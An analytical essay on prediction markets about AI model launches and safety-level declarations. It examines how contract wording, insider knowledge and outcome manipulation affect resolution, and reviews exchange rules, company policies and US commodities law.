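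| When the first ASL-3 system finished training | A disclosure by any credible research institution | Counted provisionally, resolved in November |
| Whether misuse or autonomy would be the reason for ASL-3 | A finding by Anthropic that a model qualified | "I think not yet" |

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the second question, Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, as a successor to his question for 2024. One trader, who had bought Ṁ2,750 of Yes, called for it to resolve Yes. Another, with Ṁ50 on No, replied that the question was about ASL-3 capabilities and that a model could have ASL-3 safeguards without them. Someone, apparently Mowshowitz, answered that having to deploy the precautions "makes it ASL-3".

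This is a weak argument about capability, because people also take precautions against dangers that turn out not to exist. Mowshowitz had said earlier that he would wait for Anthropic's judgment if the answer was not obvious. But his terms also allowed a Yes for "low-level autonomous capabilities", which he took to mean that reasonable people would be tempted to give the model real tasks to do on its own. Opus 4 may well have met that condition, regardless of how much it could help someone make a weapon.

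Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* used a more cautious procedure. Its creator provisionally treated the announcement as an ASL-3 disclosure, then waited six months in case Anthropic reclassified the model or someone reported an older model that qualified. Neither seems to have happened, and the question resolved to "Other" on 24 November, presumably because nobody had added the right quarter to the list of answers.

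The creator of the fourth question, Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system*, was probably the same person, but called the case "a bit dicey" and did not count the announcement. The two decisions are less inconsistent than they look because the questions had different criteria. The date question required an institution to disclose that it had access to a qualifying system. The fourth required Anthropic to have trained a model "and found it to qualify", and Anthropic had made no such finding.

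That last question could still produce a strange result. Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3* resolves Yes only if Anthropic claims to have passed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before it passes its thresholds for AI research or software engineering. If the company never firmly made the first claim, its November 2026 declaration about AI research could lead to a No, even though it activated ASL-3 because of the possibility of help with weapons.

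In the comments on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader without a bet was also confused about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it treated as if it had.

### Claude Mythos

On 26 March 2026 a leak revealed that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos, and Polymarket listed contracts on whether it would be released by certain dates. Under the rules of *Claude Mythos released by…?*, the model had to be accessible to "the general public". It also had to be named "Claude Mythos", or else Anthropic or "a consensus of credible reporting" had to confirm that it was "the same model referenced in the leak".

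Anthropic gave a preview version of Mythos to a restricted group in early April. It had initially considered the model too dangerous for general release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the company's warning that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in critical software.

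The restriction turned a bet on a product launch into a bet on a safety decision. The model existed, and chosen organisations were already using it, but a Polymarket contract on a public release by 30 April traded at around 99.9 cents for No. Anthropic was holding the model back because of what it could do, so the price was not a sign that the model was unfinished or disappointing.

#### One model, two names

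On 9 June Anthropic released two new versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with filters that sent questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), described Claude Mythos 5 as "the same model without those safety classifiers" and said it was available only to a small group of customers. The public could now use the underlying model, but not under the name Mythos.

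Differences in wording determined how exchanges settled their contracts on this launch and on the next one in September. All the contracts below required some form of general access, though Manifold's question also accepted access for software developers or through a large cloud provider.

| Contract | Which model counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, by 9 June | Named "Mythos", or "Mythos-class" according to Anthropic | Yes |
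| Kalshi, before 15 June, 1 July, 1 August and 1 September | "A model called Mythos" | No on all four |
| Kalshi, next Mythos-tier model before 1 October and 1 November | Branded "Mythos" or "Fable", except Fable 5 | Yes on both |
| Manifold, by 17 June | Named "Claude Fable" | Yes |

Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026), an archived record of the Polymarket contract, shows that it resolved Yes through UMA, Polymarket's voting system. Polymarket's *Will Claude Mythos be released on June 10* also shows the contracts with deadlines of 10, 15 and 30 June and 31 July at 100% Yes. By then, a bet on a release on exactly 10 June was worth a tenth of a cent, because Anthropic had launched the model the day before. An automated trader on Manifold had treated an Anthropic event in Tokyo on 10 June as a natural occasion for the launch.

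There is no sign of a formal dispute over the 9 June contract. Orrery's price history for it ends at 19:00 UTC that day, about two hours after the first news reports, which fits UMA's two-hour window for objections. By 13 June, the archive had recorded the contract as resolved.

The older wording could easily have caused a dispute. Under the rules in Polymarket's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 30, 2026?*, a model with another name counted only if it was the one mentioned in the leak. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes both as updates to the earlier preview. A trader holding No could have argued that the public had received the leaked model's successor. The broader wording of the 9 June contract avoided this argument by accepting any model that Anthropic called "Mythos-class". It is unclear when Polymarket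 broadened its terms, or whether it did so for every deadline.

Polymarket later treated the names as interchangeable. After Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June in response to a US government directive, Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) described the model as "also known as" Claude Mythos. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The suspension shows that Anthropic did not fully control public access to its model.

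#### What the name was worth

Kalshi's traders had expected a different outcome. On 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026), they gave a public Mythos release a 68% chance before August and an 89% chance before the end of the year. Octagon AI's *Anthropic Mythos release date prediction market odds* (2026) reports how far the prices fell on the day of the launch:

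| Deadline | Price before the fall | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 June | 61% | 1% |
| Before 1 July | 74% | 3% |
| Before 1 August | 89% | 7% |
| Before 1 January 2027 | 92% | 28% |

An employee who knew only that a Mythos-class model would launch on 9 June might have bought Yes on the July contract at 74 cents and lost almost all of that money. One who also knew the model's public name and access rules could have bought No for about 26 cents. The staff working on branding and access probably had the more valuable information, even if they knew nothing about the model's test results.

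Some of this information was already public. According to the description of Manifold's market *Claude Fable released by June 17?*, observers found an entry for "claude-fable-5" on Microsoft's cloud service in early June. A trader who took that clue seriously and read Kalshi's rules closely could have made the same bet as an insider.

The pattern repeated on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to paying subscribers and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. Hari (2026) explains in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* that Kalshi's contracts on the next Mythos-tier model closed early and paid Yes that afternoon. The contract on the release of a public model called Mythos before 2027 stayed open. Its price ranged from 13 to 39 cents within an hour, then settled at a bid of 15 cents and an ask of 24 as traders worked out that the announcement did not satisfy the contract's terms.

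Hari's rough estimate of the chance that the contract would resolve Yes was about 21%. This was an 85% chance of another Mythos-tier release by the end of the year, multiplied by a 25% chance that the public version would have the Mythos name. The second number is a forecast of Anthropic's branding and access policy. Even a very capable new model would not make the contract resolve Yes if Anthropic again called the public version Fable.

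Kalshi needed little discretion here because its rule about the name was strict and clear, but it has had harder cases. *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes a bet on whether the rapper Cardi B had performed at an event where she appeared on stage. Polymarket resolved it Yes. Kalshi judged its rules ambiguous and settled at the last traded price, paying 74 cents to holders of No and 26 cents to holders of Yes.

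The Mythos contract had a different flaw in that its rules named a competitor as the resolution source. Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?* displays Kalshi's rules with the line "Outcome verified from OpenAI", which looks like text left over from another contract. The error did not change the result, but the same page bans employees of the source organisation from trading. Read literally, that ban applied to OpenAI's staff, and Anthropic's were covered only by the separate ban on trading with material non-public information.

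### The pause on general releases

A company can settle many contracts at once by pausing. Under the pause that Eadicicco reports, deadline contracts that require Anthropic to make a new advanced model generally available in December should resolve No, regardless of what its unreleased models can do, unless the company changes its mind. Traders on the monthly leaderboard contracts also have to consider that competitors may release new models in the meantime.

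The pause's effect on Kalshi's year-end Mythos contract is less obvious. Anthropic could in principle open an existing Mythos model to the public, since it would not be a new model in the ordinary sense. This seems unlikely while the company says its safety measures need to catch up, but the wording of the pause does not clearly rule it out. There appears to be no public report of a dispute or suspicious trading over any contract the pause affected.

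Traders had already been betting on a pause in training. On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported Polymarket's 40% figure for such a pause by the end of that month. The announcement of 30 November came a month after that deadline and, in Eadicicco's account, concerned releases rather than training. Someone who correctly sensed that Anthropic was becoming more cautious would have gained nothing from it on the October contract, though it is unclear how that contract resolved.

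A bet on a training pause also needs a careful definition of "pause". A company might stop its largest training run and continue smaller ones, or postpone a run it had not yet started. In either case it could truthfully say it had paused something, and outsiders could rarely see enough of its computers to check.

### Better wording and its limits

Question writers can reduce resolver influence, though most of the available methods replace one dependence on the company with another.

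#### Outside evaluators

A market could rely on someone other than the company for the answer. A disclosure from any credible research institution could have settled the question about the first ASL-3 system, but the one that did came from Anthropic. Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access and may need its permission to publish.

An evaluator may also decline to give a clear answer, as METR did on whether Anthropic had crossed its AI research threshold by July 2026. A contract that paid if METR "found" a crossing would have had the same problem as the word "hedging" in the ASL-3 question. METR could instead agree in advance to publish a probability, and the contract would resolve Yes if that probability was above 50%. But the evaluator would then also have resolver influence, and its staff would have inside knowledge of the number that settles the contract.

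#### Public tests

Companies can hedge test scores less easily than safety findings. Manifold's market *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* counts any company's model that the public can use without a waiting list and that matches the preview's scores on at least three of five coding tests, such as 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's branding therefore cannot decide the answer.

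But the scores count only once they appear on each test's official leaderboard. A developer that announces a high score but never submits it could delay the resolution or change when traders are paid.

Polymarket's *Claude Mythos* contract lets traders bet on the model's first coding score on Chatbot Arena. It resolves No if the leaderboard stays unavailable for seven days after the model first appears on it, or if no qualifying release occurs by the end of 2026. These terms ensure that the contract resolves, but a No could reflect a poor score, a technical failure or a decision to keep the model private.

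#### Clauses for silence

Some question writers refund everyone if the company stops publishing the relevant information. The question about misuse and autonomy becomes void six months after Anthropic announces a policy that would prevent disclosure. The wait is one year in Manifold's question about when Anthropic first trained a system it claims is ASL-3.

Neither clause would have helped in May 2025. Anthropic had no policy against disclosure and published a good deal about Opus 4, but left out the one conclusion traders needed. To cover this case, a clause would have to refund traders if the company had not made a clear determination by a set date.

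Even then, the price would not give the probability that the model was dangerous. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model has passed a threshold. Suppose also that the company would clearly say so half the time if it had passed, and would clearly rule it out 90% of the time if it had not. A clear Yes then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, and a clear No has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. There is a 34% chance that the company makes no clear statement either way.

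If silence counts as No, a fair price for Yes is 30 cents. If silence leads to a refund, the price depends only on the cases where the company gives a clear answer, so it is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.36), or about 45 cents. The refund brings the price closer to 60 cents, but the price would reach 60 only if the company were equally likely to speak clearly whether the true answer was Yes or No. If the company found bad news harder to publish, the market would look too reassuring.

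#### Actions and labels

Questions about what a company does are often easier to resolve than questions about what it believes. A contract on whether Anthropic would release a model with ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 would have resolved Yes as soon as Opus 4 came out, without anyone having to interpret the word "hedging".

A contract on whether Anthropic will activate its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections measures the company's caution as well as the danger of its models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began putting the safeguards in place while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. A less cautious developer with an equally capable model might have waited. Anthropic can also redefine ASL-3, so whoever writes the contract should list specific safeguards,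 such as filters against weapons questions or a vetting process for users.

A contract that allows any model name can still depend on the company's labels. Polymarket's *Next Mythos-class model released by August 31, 2026* covered models under any name, provided that Anthropic officially described them as "Mythos-class" or similar. If Anthropic had stopped using that phrase, traders would have had to argue about what counted as similar.

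Exchanges can also list two contracts that differ in only one condition, so traders can price the company's choice. Shortly before the September launch, Kalshi's contract on any new public Mythos-tier model before November stood at 89 cents. In mid-August, the contract on a public model called Mythos, with the same deadline, had last traded at 8 cents. A model that satisfied the second contract would almost certainly have satisfied the first. The gap therefore implies that traders saw roughly an 80% chance that the company would release a new public model from this tier but no public model called Mythos. A new public model from the tier did launch on 1 September.

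## Betting on an outcome the trader can change

Anthropic decided the outcome of several contracts when it chose names and access rules for its models, apparently without regard to the bets. Someone who had bet on the outcome might make the same choices to win.

Suppose an employee of an AI developer owns No shares in a contract that a model will launch by Friday. If the employee bought them because they knew the launch had already been delayed past Friday, that is trading on a known outcome, which usually makes the market price more accurate. If the employee spreads a false rumour of a delay and sells when the price of No rises, that is price manipulation. If the employee delays the launch to make No win, that is outcome manipulation, which means changing an event to win a bet on it.

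NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life* reports that Gabriel Perez, President Trump's former teleprompter operator, used advance notice of Trump's speeches to bet on the words Trump would say. The case concerned what Perez knew about the speeches, not any change he made to them. He gave back more than $100,000 in a settlement with regulators.

### When changing the outcome pays

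A trader who buys *N* shares at an average price of *p* dollars makes a profit of *N*(1 − *p*) if they win. Changing the outcome is worthwhile only if

*N*(1 − *p*) > *c*,

where *c* is what it costs the trader to change the event, including the risk of dismissal or prosecution.

In a hypothetical case, an employee spends $50,000 on Yes shares at an average price of 25 cents. This buys 200,000 shares, which pay $200,000 if Yes wins, a profit of $150,000. The employee can make that profit only if other traders are willing to risk $150,000 on the other side. In a thin market, the employee's own purchases would drive up the price long before the employee had bought 200,000 shares.

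The risk of getting caught can outweigh the profit. If getting caught would mean giving back the $150,000 and losing another $1 million in pay, shares and legal costs, the employee would make money on average only if the chance of getting caught were below about 13%. For a profit of $5,000, the limit is about 0.5%.

The temptation grows once the employee has bought the shares. The $50,000 is already spent, so the choice is now between receiving $200,000 and receiving nothing. An employee who never planned to interfere could face this choice when their forecast starts to go wrong.

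Betting on a delay can be especially profitable for someone who can cause one. If traders give an on-time launch a 90% chance, a No share costs about 10 cents, so $20,000 buys about 200,000 shares, which would make a profit of about $180,000 if the launch is late. The return is higher when traders are more confident that the launch will happen on time.

### What the theory predicts

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a company that runs a market on whether a project will meet its deadline. The traders are employees who start with different beliefs, and each can put effort into raising or lowering the chance of success. Those who hold more Yes than No contracts help the project, and those who hold more No contracts hinder it. Some of this effort is wasted because the two groups work against each other.

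The optimist's and pessimist's efforts usually do not cancel out completely. In a version of the model with two equally risk-averse traders, the net effect raises the chance of success when the price is below 50% and lowers it when the price is above 50%. This is because the model measures effort by how far it shifts the log-odds (logit), and a given shift changes a probability more when that probability is near 50%. A shift of 0.5 raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but raises 10% only to about 15%. When the price is low, the optimist's estimate is closer to 50% than the pessimist's, so the optimist gets more from the same effort. The reverse is true when the price is high.

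The model therefore gives another reason to worry about delays to widely expected launches. But it assumes that all traders can influence the project equally easily and that everyone knows this. At an AI developer, a few traders might have a lot of influence and most would have none.

In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das modeled a market in which some of the people who decide an outcome might not bet on it. One of their examples is a software engineer who could delay a release. In the model, Alice and Bob each have private information and cast a vote, and the outcome is the average of the two votes. Alice trades first, against an automated market maker. Bob might trade after her, and if he doesn't, he votes honestly.

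If Bob is likely to trade, he and Alice collude without talking. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule with an opening price of 50%, Alice moves the price to 80% and votes Yes, or to 20% and votes No. Bob then moves it to 100% or 0% and votes as she did. Together they take all the money the market maker can lose, and Alice gets about 68% of it. She stops at 80% or 20% because Bob would earn more by voting against her if she went further. The final price predicts the vote perfectly but reveals little about what either of them knew.

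If Bob is very likely to stay out, Alice does best by moving the price to her honest estimate of the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, this requires at least an 80% chance that he will not trade, and in one of the paper's examples it requires 96%. Most of the people who work on a model launch presumably do not bet on it, which makes honest trading more likely. But a safety declaration may depend on far fewer people. If two of them had accounts on the same exchange, they would be in much the same position as Alice and Bob.

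A company could try to pay its forecasters under rules that never reward harmful actions. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied such rules in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, partly because an internal market on a product release might reward sabotage. They found that with *n* forecasters, such a rule can cost the company on the order of *n* times as much as an ordinary one in the worst case. If an ordinary scheme for 100 employees cost $1,000, one that never rewards harmful actions might cost around $100,000.

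An AI developer could afford that for an internal market, but it cannot choose the payment rules on Polymarket, where anyone can buy No shares. The developer would also have to decide which actions count as harmful. A bonus for launching on time gives staff a reason not to sabotage the launch, but also a reason to rush the safety tests.

#### Why manipulators sometimes help

A well-known 2009 result by Hanson and Ryan Oprea seems to conflict with this. They showed, in a model similar to Kyle's, that adding a manipulator can make prices more accurate. Hanson explains in *Rah Price Manipulators* that a manipulator who trades for reasons unrelated to an asset's value is in effect a noise trader. Well-informed people can profit by betting against such a trader, so more of them join the market.

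This result about price manipulation holds only if the manipulator can't change what the contract is worth. Someone who buys No to make a launch look unlikely will lose money to people who know that the launch is on schedule. But if the same person can delay the launch, the people who know the schedule lose instead, so they have a reason to stay out of the market.

The evidence on price manipulation is mixed. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, cite laboratory markets in which other traders were not fooled by the manipulators, and real-world attempts whose effects on prices soon faded. But *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites more recent work by Rasooly and Rozzi, who found that the effects can last a long time and that thin markets are easier to manipulate. Suspicion can also do damage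 without any manipulation. In the experiment in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who suspected manipulation trusted the market less and made worse decisions.

### People who bet on their own conduct

Changing an outcome can take almost no effort. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that these words were part of an $84,000 betting market on what people would say during the call. There is no public sign that Armstrong had bet on it himself. An executive who did have a secret bet on such a market could win it by saying the right words, and would risk little besides getting caught.

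George Santos, a former congressman, did bet on himself. Kalshi had a contract on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. The law firm Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) sets out what the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found:

- From 12 to 22 February, Santos bought Yes. He then asked his followers on X what suit he should wear to the address, the price rose sharply, and he sold all his Yes shares at a profit.
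- On 23 February he called his trip "a nightmare", and the price of Yes fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and it rose again.
- About 40 minutes after the video, he began buying No. On the day of the address he posted that he was watching from an airport, the price of No rose, and he sold at a profit.

Santos settled with the commission in July. He agreed to give back about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of the same size and accept a three-year trading ban. Kalshi also banned him permanently and fined him $71,356, about four times the profit, according to its *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026). Santos did not admit wrongdoing. His lawyer said Santos had intended to go and had booked a flight and a hotel before a winter storm ruined his plans, according to ABC News' *George Santos agrees to $35,000 settlement in federal probe over Kalshi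 trades* (2026).

The commission's and Kalshi's findings mainly concern Santos's misleading statements, which moved the price. Neither body is reported to have found that he stayed away in order to win. The case is therefore one of price manipulation, though Santos could also have manipulated the outcome. He made money without having to hold his shares until the contract resolved.

Kalshi has also punished political candidates for betting on their own races. NPR names three, including Laurie Buckhout, who was running for Congress in North Carolina and said she had bet on herself. Betting on winning gives a candidate little extra reason to try, since the office is usually worth far more than the bet, but a candidate who bets on losing can make sure of it by withdrawing. Similarly, an employee with No shares may find it easier to delay a launch than a colleague with Yes shares would find it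 to speed one up.

### Changing the price of Bitcoin

Dai, Jia and Yu provide much stronger evidence that traders will change an outcome if doing so is cheap enough. They studied a Polymarket contract, launched on 12 February 2026, on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over five minutes. At first, the result depended on the price at a single moment, so a trader with Yes shares could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to push the price high enough for Yes to win.

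After the contract launched, net buying or selling on the Binance exchange in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. When the contract had been close to even, about a quarter of the resulting price movement reversed within ten seconds, which would be unlikely if real news had caused it. A side with at least a 90% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but lost 34% of the time when a large late push went against it.

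Dai and colleagues identified 821 wallets as likely belonging to manipulators. These wallets made $8.2 million in the affected periods over two months. The researchers chose them partly by their profits, so some of the owners may just have been lucky. The wallets only broke even in other periods, so general trading skill doesn't easily explain their profits.

In August, Polymarket began using Bitcoin's average price over a window to settle bets, and it soon set that window at the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the deciding price by only a sixth as much as before. The suspicious buying and selling largely disappeared, and the late pushes that remained no longer helped their side win. These changes are better evidence of manipulation than the profits because they do not depend on selecting winners beforehand.

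The people who pushed the price of Bitcoin could try again every five minutes and did not need access to confidential plans. An employee of an AI developer might get a few chances a year and would risk their career each time. The study is therefore more directly relevant to contracts that outsiders can influence, or whose result depends on a single moment.

### Leaderboard contracts

Some contracts on AI models depend on a leaderboard's ranking at a single moment. The contract in Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?* would resolve to whichever model Chatbot Arena ranked first at noon Eastern time. A company can affect the outcome without breaking the leaderboard's rules, because it decides which models to submit and when. Polymarket would not add models after the contract opened, and any unlisted model counted as "Other". The leading company could therefore have caused bets on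 its current model to lose by releasing a better one.

People outside the company can also try to influence the ranking, since it is based on users' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found, in an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, that roughly a thousand votes could promote or demote a model if the leaderboard had no defences. The real site already had bot protection, voting rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users. By July 2025 its developers were also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. Huang and colleagues estimate that such defences make an attack substantially more expensive, so a thousand votes would probably not be enough on the live site.

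The 20 June contract had only 105 traders and $8,000 in volume, so a manipulator could have won little. June's monthly contract on Anthropic, with $1.95 million in volume, would have been a more tempting target. The contract that paid if OpenAI reached first place "however briefly" before the end of June had a different weakness, because an attack needed to work only for a moment. Using a model's average rank over several days would make both kinds of contract harder to manipulate, as averaging did for Bitcoin.

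AI developers have a much stronger reason than any bet to want a high rank, since it helps them attract customers. A company that submits a model tuned to please voters may change who wins the bets even if nobody involved has placed one.

### Launches and safety declarations

The amounts bet on AI launches are tiny compared with the value of the companies. The range that traders thought most likely for Anthropic's valuation at its share offering started at $1.5 trillion. A 0.01% fall from that figure would cost shareholders $150 million, which is 25 times the volume of the Gemini 3.0 contracts. It would make no sense for a company of that size to change a safety decision to win a bet.

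If a delay lowers the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 0.1%, the shareholders together lose $1.5 billion, but an employee with $1 million in shares loses only $1,000, far less than the $150,000 profit in the invented case. The company's commercial interests therefore do little to discourage the employee directly. The risk of losing their job or being prosecuted should discourage most people, as should the small size of most of these markets and their own sense of responsibility.

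One employee could rarely bring a launch forward, because many people have to finish their work and approve it, but delaying one is easier. If a contract expires on Friday and the company plans to launch on Thursday, raising a problem that takes two days to check is enough to change the result, unless colleagues take over the work or find that the problem isn't real, or executives decide to go ahead anyway. With several weeks left before the deadline, a two-day delay would probably make no difference.

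A safeguard declaration usually needs approval from senior people, so a junior employee could not issue one alone. An executive could more easily shift its date by a few days and might have a plausible reason, such as waiting for another test. But the contracts that directly named a safety level paid only mana, so the financial temptation would come mainly from release contracts. People outside the company may also have influence, such as the US officials whose directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

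Silence may endanger safety more than a deliberate delay would. An employee who has bet Yes on a launch by Friday has a reason not to mention a worrying test result on Wednesday. Staying silent takes no effort, and investigators would struggle to distinguish it from an honest misjudgment. If employees can also bet on No, colleagues might suspect that someone who raises a genuine concern just before a deadline is trying to win money.

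No one at an AI developer appears to be publicly known to have changed the timing of a launch or a safety declaration to win a bet. The accusations against OpenAI and Google employees concern confidential information, not interference with the outcome. This is only limited reassurance, because companies often delay launches for ordinary reasons and outsiders would be unlikely to spot a delay that someone had caused to win a bet.

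Exchanges could make such a delay less profitable by avoiding sharp deadlines. A contract could pay a thirtieth of a dollar less for each day that passes before the launch, instead of paying a dollar for a launch by 30 June and nothing for one on 1 July. A one-day delay would then change the value of 200,000 shares by about $6,700 instead of $200,000.

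## Platform rules, company policies and the law

An AI company employee who bets on the company's next launch may be breaking the exchange's rules, the employer's policy and US law. The exchange's rules are usually the broadest, because an exchange can ban whole groups of people without proving that anyone misused a secret. US law is narrower, and courts have hardly tested it on event contracts.

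### What the platforms ban

Polymarket published its current integrity rules on 23 March 2026. They prohibit trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and trading by people who can influence the outcome. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Publishes Enhanced Market Integrity Rules for US, DeFi Platforms* reports that the rules apply to both the US exchange and the international platform, and cover market creators and market makers as well as ordinary traders. Polymarket can suspend accounts, restrict trading and cancel trades.

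Polymarket had earlier welcomed traders who knew more than the public. It published the rules amid growing criticism of bets on wars and political crises. DeFi Rate describes a case in which users threatened a journalist to try to change a report on an Iranian missile strike, because a Polymarket contract depended on it. An outside evaluator whose findings settled a large contract about an AI model could face similar pressure.

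The bans that use the words "stolen" and "illegal" do not cover traders who learned something lawfully, so they add little to the law. The ban on trading by people who can influence the outcome adds more, because it applies even to people who have no secret information. But a suspension may not deter an insider on the international platform who can withdraw the profit before being suspended and then open another wallet.

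Kalshi tries to stop some insiders before they trade by screening people including political candidates, campaign staff, athletes and referees, according to its *Stopping insider trading*. Its software checks every trade for odd timing, unlikely win rates and signs of coordination. Kalshi immediately freezes flagged accounts so that their owners cannot withdraw any profit while its compliance team reviews the accounts' funding and history. Penalties include repayment of profits, fines and permanent bans, and Kalshi reports every confirmed violation to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Kalshi says it has carried out more than 200 investigations.

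One of these cases involved an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. Kalshi's software flagged the editor's trades because almost every bet on markets about MrBeast's videos had won, despite long odds. Several users had also noticed the pattern in the public trading data and sent tips. Kalshi found that the editor probably had access to confidential information, and it says the penalty was a five-year ban and a "10×" fine. An AI company employee who made a single bet on a launch would not leave a pattern of unlikely wins, so the same software might well miss them.

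Kalshi does not list AI developers' staff among the groups it screens, but its rules still cover them. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both barred employees from trading contracts tied to their employers. Under such a rule, an Anthropic accountant who knows nothing about the next model is barred from betting on its release. The exchange needs to establish only where the trader works, not what they knew. Kalshi checks employment in selected markets, but it is unclear whether these include contracts on AI launches.

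Kalshi also claims that no insider trading rules exist on unregulated platforms, which has not been true of Polymarket's international site since March.

Manifold has been far more relaxed about insiders. In 2023 it declined to delete the question about the extinction statement, and one of its employees welcomed insiders' trades on the launch of GPT-4. Its staff worried more about people resolving questions dishonestly.

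### What companies tell their staff

OpenAI and Anthropic say staff may not use confidential information on prediction markets, and OpenAI has dismissed an employee for doing so. Google called the Year in Search bets a serious breach of its policies. It is unclear whether any of the three also bans employees without confidential information from betting on their own company.

A company that bans only the misuse of confidential information has to show that the employee had such information and used it. An engineer who bought Yes shares the day before a launch could claim to have followed public rumours. If the company banned its employees from making any bets about it, the trade alone would be a breach. Such a ban would also stop harmless bets, and the company would still have to find out about the employee's account.

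Morrison Foerster's *Prediction Markets and the Law of Insider Trading*, a law firm's guide for employers, recommends putting the rule on prediction-market trading in the general code of conduct. Insider trading policies often cover only securities and apply only to directors, officers and other staff who are likely to see financial secrets. Such a policy could miss many of the people who prepare a launch at an AI developer. The guide also suggests that companies require employees to disclose any prediction-market accounts and certify regularly that they have not traded on inside information. These steps would deter careless staff more than someone who trades through a secret Polymarket wallet.

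The companies' statements refer to staff, so it is unclear whether they cover others, such as outside evaluators and employees' families. Outside evaluators typically sign confidentiality agreements, and Apollo Research also keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off evaluations of it. An evaluator who has bet $5,000 against a launch arguably has such an interest, but rules written with company shares in mind may not make that clear. Naming event contracts in the rules would fix this. Family members usually have no agreement with the company, so it relies on employees not to tell them its secrets.

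### Misappropriation and commodities law

US courts recognise two kinds of insider trading in shares. In the classical kind, a company insider trades the company's shares in breach of a duty to its shareholders. In the second kind, misappropriation, someone trades on confidential information in breach of a duty to the source of that information. Macey and Enriques trace misappropriation to *United States v. O'Hagan*, in which the Supreme Court held that a trader can commit this fraud without owing a duty to the person on the other side of the trade.

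A case against an OpenAI employee who bets on a model launch would normally rest on misappropriation, because the employee owes a duty to OpenAI. The classical theory of insider trading does not fit, since the employee is usually trading with a stranger to whom they owe no special duty.

Securities law applies only where a security is involved, and most event contracts are not securities. Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act fills part of this gap by prohibiting manipulative or deceptive devices in connection with futures, commodity sales and swaps. Swaps are, broadly, contracts whose payments depend on a future price or event. The CFTC adopted Rule 180.1 under that section in 2011, modelling it on the main US securities fraud rule, and it covers intentional or reckless fraud.

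Rule 180.1 does not require traders to share what they know. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that trading on relevant private information is fraud only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of an existing duty to its source. A hobbyist who finds an unreleased model's name in public code can therefore bet on it, while an employee who read the same name in an internal launch plan generally cannot.

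Traders also have to correct a statement if staying silent would make it misleading. If Firstuserhere had been betting real money on the extinction statement, his early denial that he had inside information might have become evidence of fraud once he learned the secret and kept buying.

Since the duty is owed to the source of the information, the source can presumably waive it. If a developer allowed its staff to bet on launch dates, prosecutors would struggle to argue that those employees had misappropriated anything. The same would be true of a company that bet on its own plans, because the information would be its own. Exchange rules against trading by people who can influence the outcome would still apply, as would the law against manipulation.

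#### The 2026 advisories

The CFTC's enforcement division set out its position on 25 February 2026, in an advisory about the MrBeast editor and a candidate for governor of California who had bet on himself. According to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026), a trader can break the rules by trading while having direct or indirect influence over the outcome, or by trading on confidential information in breach of a duty, such as one owed to an employer. Most of the staff who work on a model launch would have such influence or information. However, the division said only that the two traders had "potentially" violated Rule 180.1, and Kalshi, rather than a court, had punished them.

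On 12 March, the CFTC's market oversight staff wrote to all the exchanges it regulates. Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the letter as supportive of event contracts, though it repeated the exchanges' existing obligations, including the requirement to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. In *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, Akin Gump expects regulators to look more closely at contracts that depend on the actions of one person or a small group. A safeguard declaration fits that description better than a model launch does.

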